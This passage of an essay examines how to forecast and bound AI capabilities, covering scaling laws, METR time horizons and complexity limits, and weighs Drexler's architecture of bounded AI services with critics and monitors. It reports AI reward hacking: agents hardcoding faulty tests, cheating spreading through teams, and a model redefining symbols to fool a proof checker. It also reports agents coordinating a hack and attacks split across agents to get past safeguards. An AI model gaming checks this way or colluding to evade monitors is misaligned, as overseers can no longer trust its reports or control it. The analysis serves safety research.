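The proof soon weakens above the level of a single person. Universities and companies show what thousands of cooperating minds can achieve, so a society of machine minds could achieve as much if the machines matched the people and cooperated equally well. But no brain or institution shows that a mind could surpass von Neumann by as much as he surpassed an average person. Human heads have to fit through the birth canal, nerve signals are slow, and evolution hardly selected for skill at mathematics, so there is good reason to expect room for improvement, but we can't tell from these limits how much.

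In mathematics, the best example is now an AI model. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes how, in October 2026, OpenAI published an unreleased model's results on 372 problems. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards for as long as he had known her. A better example raises this kind of lower bound, but only for the work that the example does, which here was solving precisely stated problems whose answers a computer could often check.

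The brain also doesn't prove how much more a greater intelligence could accomplish. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, the "intelligence fizzle", people can build machines as capable as von Neumann, but millions of them accomplish only slightly more than one. He supposes that an AI gains log(w) from putting an amount of work w into improving itself, then adds that gain to w and repeats the process. If w is 1,000, the first gain is 6.908, the second is 6.915, and the third is less than 0.001 higher.

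His other scenarios have larger returns. Improvement could compound at the pace of the world economy, which corresponds to a k slightly above 1, or it could explode because an AI can enlarge and redesign its own mind, which people never could. The existence of brains is compatible with all of these outcomes.

### Scaling laws

The regularity that comes closest to a law for learned systems is a scaling law, which links a trained model's error to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula:

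L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training text. L is the average error in predicting the next token. The error for each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. The 1.69 remains however large N and D become, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

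The researchers' main model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values, the second term is 0.083 and the third is 0.163, so the predicted error is about 1.94. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so making both ten times larger requires about a hundred times as much.

| Weights | Tokens | Computing power | Predicted error | Typical probability given to the right token |
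|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 16.3% |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 17.3% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 | 18.5% |

Extrapolations of this kind have worked well. In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI says it predicted the model's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that training runs could become about 10,000 times larger than the largest of early 2025 before they reach limits on power and other resources. Predicting the error of those runs from the early 2025 ones would therefore mean extrapolating about as far as OpenAI did.

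But we cannot tell from the table what any of these models could do. The error is an average over all text, most of which is ordinary. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the decisive step in a hard calculation, and a larger model has a 99 per cent probability of getting such steps right, up from 1 per cent for a smaller one. The larger model has an important new ability, but its average error is only 0.0005 lower. The difference between the first two rows of the table is more than 200 times as large.

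Abilities can also appear suddenly while the error falls smoothly. If a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete the task in 0.6 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it will succeed in 37 per cent of attempts, and at 99.9 per cent, in 90 per cent. A forecaster who knew the error per step could predict this jump, but for most valuable tasks nobody knows which steps matter or how reliable a future model will be at each. OpenAI did use smaller models to predict GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, but those problems already existed and the smaller models could solve some of them.

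*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly holds that scores on familiar measures often rise predictably, while new abilities emerge in "subtle and surprising ways". Its example is the difference between GPT-2, which wrote grammatical nonsense, and GPT-4, which answered questions about science and law. According to the paper, the change came from something like a ten-million-fold increase in effective computing power. That figure includes what developers add after the main training, such as better prompts and the use of tools, which the formula for L doesn't cover.

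The 1.69 measures how unpredictable the text is to an ideal reader, who might be far more capable than the people who wrote it. It is therefore not a ceiling on ability, though it is sometimes mistaken for one. For example, a web page may list large numbers, each followed by its prime factors. The author could have produced the list by multiplying primes, but a model that predicted the factors perfectly would have to factor the numbers. A scaling law forecasts average error, and sets neither a lower nor an upper bound on what the model can do.

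### Trends in measured ability

Other forecasters extrapolate abilities directly rather than the error. The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It records how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and by the time of the report the best public models reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

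If the trend continued for a year, 27 hours would become about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. With a doubling time of seven months, close to the average from 2019 to 2025, it would become about 90 hours, so the forecast depends on which past period the forecaster extrapolates from.

Such forecasts have a short but respectable record. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, estimated from the long-run trend that the best horizon would be a little under 20 hours at the end of the year. She raised her median guess to 24 hours because progress seemed to have sped up. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her guess already felt much too conservative. The November figure was 27 hours, close to her guess, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

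The 12-hour estimate had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours might really be 12 or 62. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the growth rate. He could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks seem shorter than they are and might still affect the trend.

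The same proportional increase in human time can also add very different amounts of difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart can hide large changes in how hard the next doubling is.

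A long time horizon in programming also does not imply an equally long one elsewhere. Models did worse on the tasks in METR's update that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, but a computer cannot check much of the work that a superintelligence would need to do, such as choosing a line of research.

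ARC-AGI-3 shows how little warning a trend can give. It is a set of small games in which the player has to work out the rules and the aim without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, and the best models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, although a line drawn through the March scores would have been almost flat.

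Astra's perfect score came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 per cent, below the 79 per cent of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model was the same in both of Astra's runs, so its standard score greatly understated what it could do. A success proves that a model can do a task, which gives a lower bound on its abilities, but a failure may mean only that the testers haven't found the right setup. A low score therefore can't give safety engineers the upper bound they need.

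The trend in AI progress may also speed up if AI systems do more of the research that improves AI, which is the feedback that Yudkowsky compared to k. METR investigated this at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays METR's main finding that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's own contribution.

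Outsiders can't properly check whether AI R&D is accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it. But even the possibility of acceleration greatly widens the forecast. If the doubling time of the time horizon fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, the horizon a year later would be about 2,700 hours instead of 270. METR's measurements are something like the neutron counts in Fermi's pile, but nobody has a theory that predicts where the next threshold lies.

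### Limits from complexity theory

None of the substitutes so far is a useful upper bound on what a learned system will be able to do. Complexity theory, the study of how many steps a computation needs, can supply some, and they apply to every program, whether people wrote it or training produced it. Complexity theorists call these results "lower bounds" because they prove that a task needs at least a certain number of steps, but a lower bound on steps is an upper bound on what an AI could do.

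Matrix multiplication is a recent example. The method taught in schools multiplies two n × n grids of numbers in about n³ steps. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that n^2.25 is enough. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that in November the company also proved that no smaller exponent is possible. For 10,000 × 10,000 grids, that is about a billion steps instead of a trillion, leaving out a constant factor that may be very large. A superintelligence could look for a smaller constant, but it could not find a method of adding and multiplying the entries that has a smaller exponent.

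Most of the cited limits are less secure because they depend on unproved assumptions, the most important being that P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nearly all experts believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, but nobody had proved this by the start of December 2026. Aaronson now feels that a proof is not far off.

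The Unique Games proof concerns approximate answers. The Max Cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, but since the 1990s a fast method has guaranteed at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum number of links. Theorists had shown that guaranteeing any more would also be NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture was true. With the conjecture proved, that result is now a theorem, as are similar results for many other optimisation problems. Moshkovitz noticed that OpenAI had also proved the Max Cut result without relying on Unique Games.

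The limit on Max Cut used to depend on two assumptions, and now depends only on P ≠ NP. If somebody proves that too, no AI running on an ordinary computer will have a fast method that guarantees 88 per cent of the best possible cut on every network.

### Assumptions that failed

Other assumptions fared worse in the same month:

| Problem | Task | Steps that people assumed it needs | Steps that are enough |
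|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | Decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero | About n² | n^1.9992 |
| All-pairs shortest paths | Find the shortest route between every two of n places | About n³ | n^2.9995 |
| 3-SAT | Satisfy a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, with three variables in each | 2^(c × n), for some constant c | 2^(c × n × log log n / √log n), for some constant c |

The improvements are tiny in practice. For a billion numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, and it halves the work only beyond about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. For shortest paths, the work halves only beyond about 10⁶⁰² places. In the 3-SAT formula, n has to grow from a million to about 10¹⁰⁰ before the fraction that multiplies it halves. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuted the 3-SAT assumption, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for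 3-SAT* (2026) describes a method that also counts all the solutions.

Using these assumptions to bound a superintelligence would therefore have been wrong in principle but nearly right for any computation of realistic size. This is only partly reassuring, because nobody has shown that the exponents won't fall further. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch suggests new assumptions, such as that 3SUM needs at least about n^1.5 steps. He adds that they may stand only until an AI refutes them.

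Gasarch also published notes from two years earlier on why he had believed the old assumptions. His main evidence was that many people had tried to find faster methods and failed. He had a stronger reason to believe P ≠ NP, because a fast method for one NP-hard problem would give fast methods for every problem in NP, which seems too good to be true. He regretted that he knew of no comparable theorem for 3SUM or shortest paths. Decades of human failure are good evidence about what people will find difficult, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable system will find impossible.

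The history of the 3SUM result supports this. Anthropic's Claude found the algorithm, and *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplified and extended it. The algorithm's central idea is a fast way to calculate selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. Existing methods calculated either all the entries or each wanted entry separately. The new method adapts an algorithm from 1982 and omits the operations needed only for unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches from other starting points without success.

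A single algorithm refuted both assumptions because of earlier work meant to show how hard these problems were. Researchers had proved that anyone who could quickly find the triangles in a certain kind of sparse network could also solve 3SUM and shortest paths quickly. Since both problems seemed hard, they concluded that finding the triangles must be hard too, and many experts came to regard it as one of the most reliably hard problems in the field. But the proofs also showed how to turn a fast way of finding the triangles into faster methods for the other problems, and Claude's method supplied the fast way. An analyst who had counted each assumption as separate support for a limit on AI would have counted the same support several times.

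Theorists had proved that 3SUM takes about n² steps, but only for programs that work by testing the signs of simple sums of three of the numbers. Those proofs are still correct, but they don't cover the new algorithm, which converts the numbers into a problem about networks. Smalley's argument against assemblers had the same weakness, since it covered only machines with fingers. Limits like these apply to a class of methods, so they don't bound what a system can do if it can invent a method outside that class.

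Even an unconditional limit on computation can leave room for great ability. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that computing perfect play in chess, generalised to boards of any size, takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the board. Their proof relies on no unproved assumption and applies to every computer. Chess programs have still beaten the best human players since the 1990s, because beating a person does not require perfect play.

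## Does building systems out of learned parts rescue the method?

An engineer who cannot calculate what a large network will do can still decide what to connect it to, what resources it may use and who checks its work. Drexler bases his analysis of AI on such decisions. He asks what people could make from many AI systems with limited jobs, while other writers ask what a superintelligent mind would do. The *About the Author* page on his newsletter's website describes this work as applying the methods he developed for molecular engineering.

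### Services instead of a mind

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes thinking about advanced AI in terms of services, which are tasks a system performs for a client, instead of the usual picture of a single agent with its own goals. His main example is a superhuman translator, which might need to know a lot of history, psychology and chemistry, but whose every job would still be to turn one text into another. He argues that if its developers trained it for both quality and efficiency, it would use its knowledge only for translating. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in his 2019 *Book Review* that such a system could still be a translation app even if it handled hundreds of languages and complicated puns.

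A fixed set of services would not amount to general intelligence, because new tasks keep turning up. Drexler therefore includes developing new services among the services. If AI can gradually take over human tasks, it can take over the tasks that make up AI research, such as designing networks and testing them. Progress could then accelerate as much as in Yudkowsky's scenarios without any system having to rewrite itself. Some systems would build and test a translator, for example, and the finished translator would not change. People learn while they work, but a company can train a network, freeze its weights and run thousands of copies that learn nothing further. It can also test the frozen network at length before releasing it.

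Drexler accepts that nobody may ever understand the networks inside these services. He holds that "component-level opacity is compatible with effective system-level transparency". An engineer can know what data went into a component, how much computing power it gets and where its output goes, without being able to interpret its weights.

### Organising parts that nobody trusts

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) also expects AI systems by default to apply their intelligence when given a task and otherwise to pursue nothing. He reasons that evolution selected whole animals for surviving and reproducing, so a drive to survive underlies everything else in an animal's mind. Training selects weights that perform well on tasks, and the system's own survival is not part of the score. He compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing.

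He allows for exceptions. Language models learn from text by and about people who want power and fear death, and they can reproduce those patterns. Some kinds of reinforcement learning or commercial pressure could also produce systems that protect themselves. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a summary of his recent essays, he admits that the title about AI not wanting anything "drops important qualifiers". His argument is about what training will usually produce, so it can't guarantee how a particular system will turn out. For example, an Anthropic model learned to cheat on programming tests and then sabotaged unrelated work, although its training had not rewarded sabotage.

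The case for safety therefore rests mainly on how people arrange the parts. Drexler recommends the arrangement that large organisations already use:

1. Several AI systems propose competing plans, and others criticise them.
2. People choose a plan, with AI advisers to point out problems.
3. Specialised systems carry out the steps, each with limited authority and a fixed budget.
4. Other systems monitor the results and report back, so that people can revise the plan.

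The limits apply to what each system may do and spend, not to how clever it is. Drexler says this arrangement prevents some failures, reduces others and does not affect the rest.

The planners, critics and monitors might conspire. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) reprints his answer to this worry from the 2019 report, an idea he says Minsky urged him to publish around 1990. Conspiracy is harder among many members with different histories and opposed aims than among a few similar ones who can talk freely and watch one another over many rounds. It is also harder when information passes only through narrow channels and when a single defector can expose the plot. He thinks good engineers would choose most of the conditions that make conspiracy harder anyway, for example by using several different critics just to catch bad answers.

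### What replaces stiffness

Drexler chose stiff parts for his nanomachines, which made them easier to analyse but harder to manufacture. In AI he again prefers an architecture that he can analyse, with fixed components, bounded tasks and few connections, but this time he claims that he gives up almost nothing by choosing it. He says that the services model both describes how companies already develop AI and prescribes how they should continue.

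Some of the resulting limits are nearly as solid as those of ordinary engineering. If a program can only return text, it cannot itself transfer money, whatever its weights contain. A spending cap of 1,000 dollars works however capable the system is, provided the software enforcing the cap has no flaw the system can exploit. These limits are upper bounds on what a component can do directly, not on what its words may persuade a reader to do.

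Showing that a trained component will do its job is much harder. A gear's stiffness follows from its shape and its chemical bonds, and the calculation covers every load within the stated range. For a trained component, engineers have to count failures on a sample of inputs. To be 95 per cent confident that it succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time, they need 299 tests in a row without a failure. To show with the same confidence that it fails no more than once in a million times, they need about three million. Even then, the result applies only to inputs like those in the tests. A translation component that did well on news articles may still mistranslate contracts.

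### Ten components and a checker

Suppose a job passes through ten components, each of which succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and all ten must succeed. If their failures are independent, the job succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4 per cent. The success rate would be 99 per cent if the components always failed on the same jobs, and exactly 90 per cent if no two ever failed on the same job. It is therefore at least 90 per cent however the failures are related.

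Building a system from learned components looks like the way Drexler combined gears and bearings into a factory. But each component must be 99 per cent reliable on the inputs it actually receives, and most of these come from other components. Testing the sixth component on correct inputs does not show how it will handle a slightly wrong result from the fifth.

Independence becomes essential once the designer adds checkers. Without checkers, about 9.6 per cent of jobs contain an error. Suppose each checker misses a tenth of the faulty jobs. The table compares checkers whose misses are independent with checkers that share half of their misses because some errors get past all of them.

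| Number of checkers | Undetected errors, if misses are independent | Undetected errors, if half of each checker's misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96% | 0.96% |
| 2 | 0.096% | 0.50% |
| 3 | 0.0096% | 0.48% |

With three independent checkers, about one job in 10,000 would contain an undetected error. If the checkers tend to miss the same errors, the figure is about one in 200, and adding more checkers would hardly improve it. An engineer who tested the checkers one at a time would not notice the difference, because each would have a 10 per cent miss rate in both cases.

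Drexler's conditions against conspiracy would also make shared mistakes less likely, since components with different training should have different weaknesses. But he has also proposed "role architectures", systems built from language models, which he notes can readily play diverse roles. If a designer tells one copy of a model to write and another to criticise, the two still have identical weights and may overlook the same things.

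### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test how much agents influence one another. The agents received programming problems from ImpossibleBench, each with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. Their instructions were to report any task they could not complete and not to write code aimed at particular tests. An agent could cheat, for example, by making its program return the wrong answer that the test required. It could also stay honest by reporting the fault or by submitting correct code that would fail the test.

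In most of the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model Vaid used most. They come from several experiments with slightly different instructions, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
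|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat with no label | 64% |
| A cheat with no label, and a teammate's warning in the team chat | 21% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

One sentence in the instructions also made a large difference to how often agents cheated. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do so. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated.

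The independence assumption does not hold for such teams. GPT-4.1 cheated 9 per cent of the time when the record contained no accepted cheat, and 86 per cent of the time when it contained one. At those rates, two independent agents would both cheat in about 0.8 per cent of cases, but if the second can see the first one's accepted work, both would cheat in about 7.7 per cent. The first agent is no more likely to cheat, but the second agent's agreement is a much weaker check. A gear does not become softer when its neighbour bends, but these agents failed at different rates in a team than tests on single agents would have found.

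Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over the next three rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of agents without one.

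Other results favour Drexler. The AI reviewer was another copy of GPT-5.6 Luna, yet it approved only 1 of the 172 cheats it examined. In this case, giving the same model a different role was enough to make it a good critic. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, 59 also cheated, but a reviewer with the same miss rate would on average have approved fewer than one of their submissions. However, the cheats were fairly easy to recognise because the code usually singled out particular test inputs. A subtler error might have fooled both the author and the reviewer.

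Limiting the information carried over from earlier work also reduced cheating. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that started with an empty record. The rate was 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Following Drexler's advice to use fixed models that treat each problem afresh would have prevented most of the carry-over.

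The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often cheating starts in ordinary use.

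### Pressure to connect the parts

Drexler's conditions are not easy to keep, because communication between components has advantages. Anthropic compared agents that searched for software vulnerabilities independently with a team that could coordinate. The team could concentrate on the most promising places, and its members built tools and learned to specialise. Anthropic expects this way of working to prevail. That supports Drexler's belief in specialisation, but it also gives companies a reason to widen the communication channels that he wants to keep narrow.

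Coordination has already caused trouble outside experiments. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a group of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company. He concludes that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups. He also describes hackers who divided an attack among several AI agents to get past the models' safeguards. This is a particular problem for an approach based on bounded tasks, because a component given only a small, innocent-looking task may be unable to detect that the whole project is harmful. The people or systems that assign the tasks therefore need checking too.

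### Parts that can be proved correct

The original method works almost unchanged for programs that come with a mathematical proof of correctness. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler expects AI models increasingly to write such programs and their proofs together. A simple, conventional program can check each step of a proof without sharing the blind spots of the network that wrote it, and the result holds for every input the proof covers. If a network produces a sorting program and a valid proof that the program sorts every list, nobody needs to know how the network found either.

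However, the proof establishes only its opening statement, and somebody has to check that this statement means what people intended. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, an agent in a Google DeepMind experiment found that it could redefine the symbols in a conjecture. This made the conjecture trivially true without changing its text, and the checker accepted the proof. A shared library stored accepted proofs automatically, so other agents found the trick when they looked there for techniques. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems, but each proof was valid only for the redefined statement, not the intended one.

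Designers can prevent this trick by keeping the definitions where agents cannot change them. But many jobs in Drexler's architecture, such as judging which of two plans is wiser, have no precise statement to prove. For these jobs, designers still depend on learned critics and on measurements of how often those critics are wrong.

### People want agents

Another objection is that Drexler's architecture may be possible but unpopular. An agent that takes over a whole job saves its user from dividing up the work and supervising each step. According to Vaid, agents that plan, use tools and act with little human direction are ubiquitous in modern work by 2026. Companies also use the same large model for translation, programming and conversation. This looks less like a collection of narrow services than Drexler's examples from 2019 did.

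Drexler had foreseen part of this. He wrote in 2019 that people would want AI systems that plan and act in the world. A discussion titled *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him also conceding that dangerous superintelligent agents "could emerge with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". He said his aim was to widen the range of systems that safety researchers consider. In June 2025, in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, he described being a generalist as one more specialised role within a larger system.

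In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he adds that present "agentic" systems mostly organise work on particular tasks and do not pursue goals of their own. This is a fair description of a programming agent that fixes a fault and stops, and also of Vaid's agents, many of which broke an explicit rule to finish a small task. An agent with a bounded task has no motive to gather resources without end, but it still has plenty of motives to cut corners.

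Drexler's argument that people will not want to hand over the most important decisions is weaker. He accepts that markets and battlefields reward fast reactions, which may push people to give AI tactical control. He thinks strategy is different because speed matters less and people have time to evaluate advice. That may be true of a decision that takes a government months. But it is a claim about how institutions behave under competition, and no analysis of the architecture can support it.

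Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has followed Drexler's work for more than a decade, offers a better defence in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*. He explains that Drexler is describing what people could build, so that they can choose better. Drexler is not predicting how they will build AI, nor quite prescribing how they should. Drexler writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that "predictions and odds are for spectators; participants weigh options." Cotton-Barratt also notes that Drexler mostly leaves aside some subjects, including when people would want agents.

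On this reading, the popularity of agents does not refute him. The claim that only an autonomous superintelligence could cure a disease or secure a country's computers is false if even one alternative would work. A government that knew of such an alternative could fund it or require it for dangerous work, even if most companies preferred something else.

To make that choice, the government would need to know how well the alternative works and what its drawbacks are. *Nanosystems* gave figures for its factory's mass, power consumption and error rate, which sceptics could attack. Drexler's essays on AI mostly describe roles and connections, and Cotton-Barratt warns readers that they are abstract. The essays give no figures for how many errors a set of AI critics would miss, or how much human decisions would slow the work. Until somebody supplies such figures, the critics and monitors are black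 boxes in Jones's sense.

A designer can get some of the figures from experiments, by trying different arrangements of the same components and counting the failures. Vaid found that one warning in the team chat cut the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But after the shared record had labelled a cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid therefore advises warning teams before the system accepts any work, and accepting code only after hidden tests. Nobody has tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop them from spreading.
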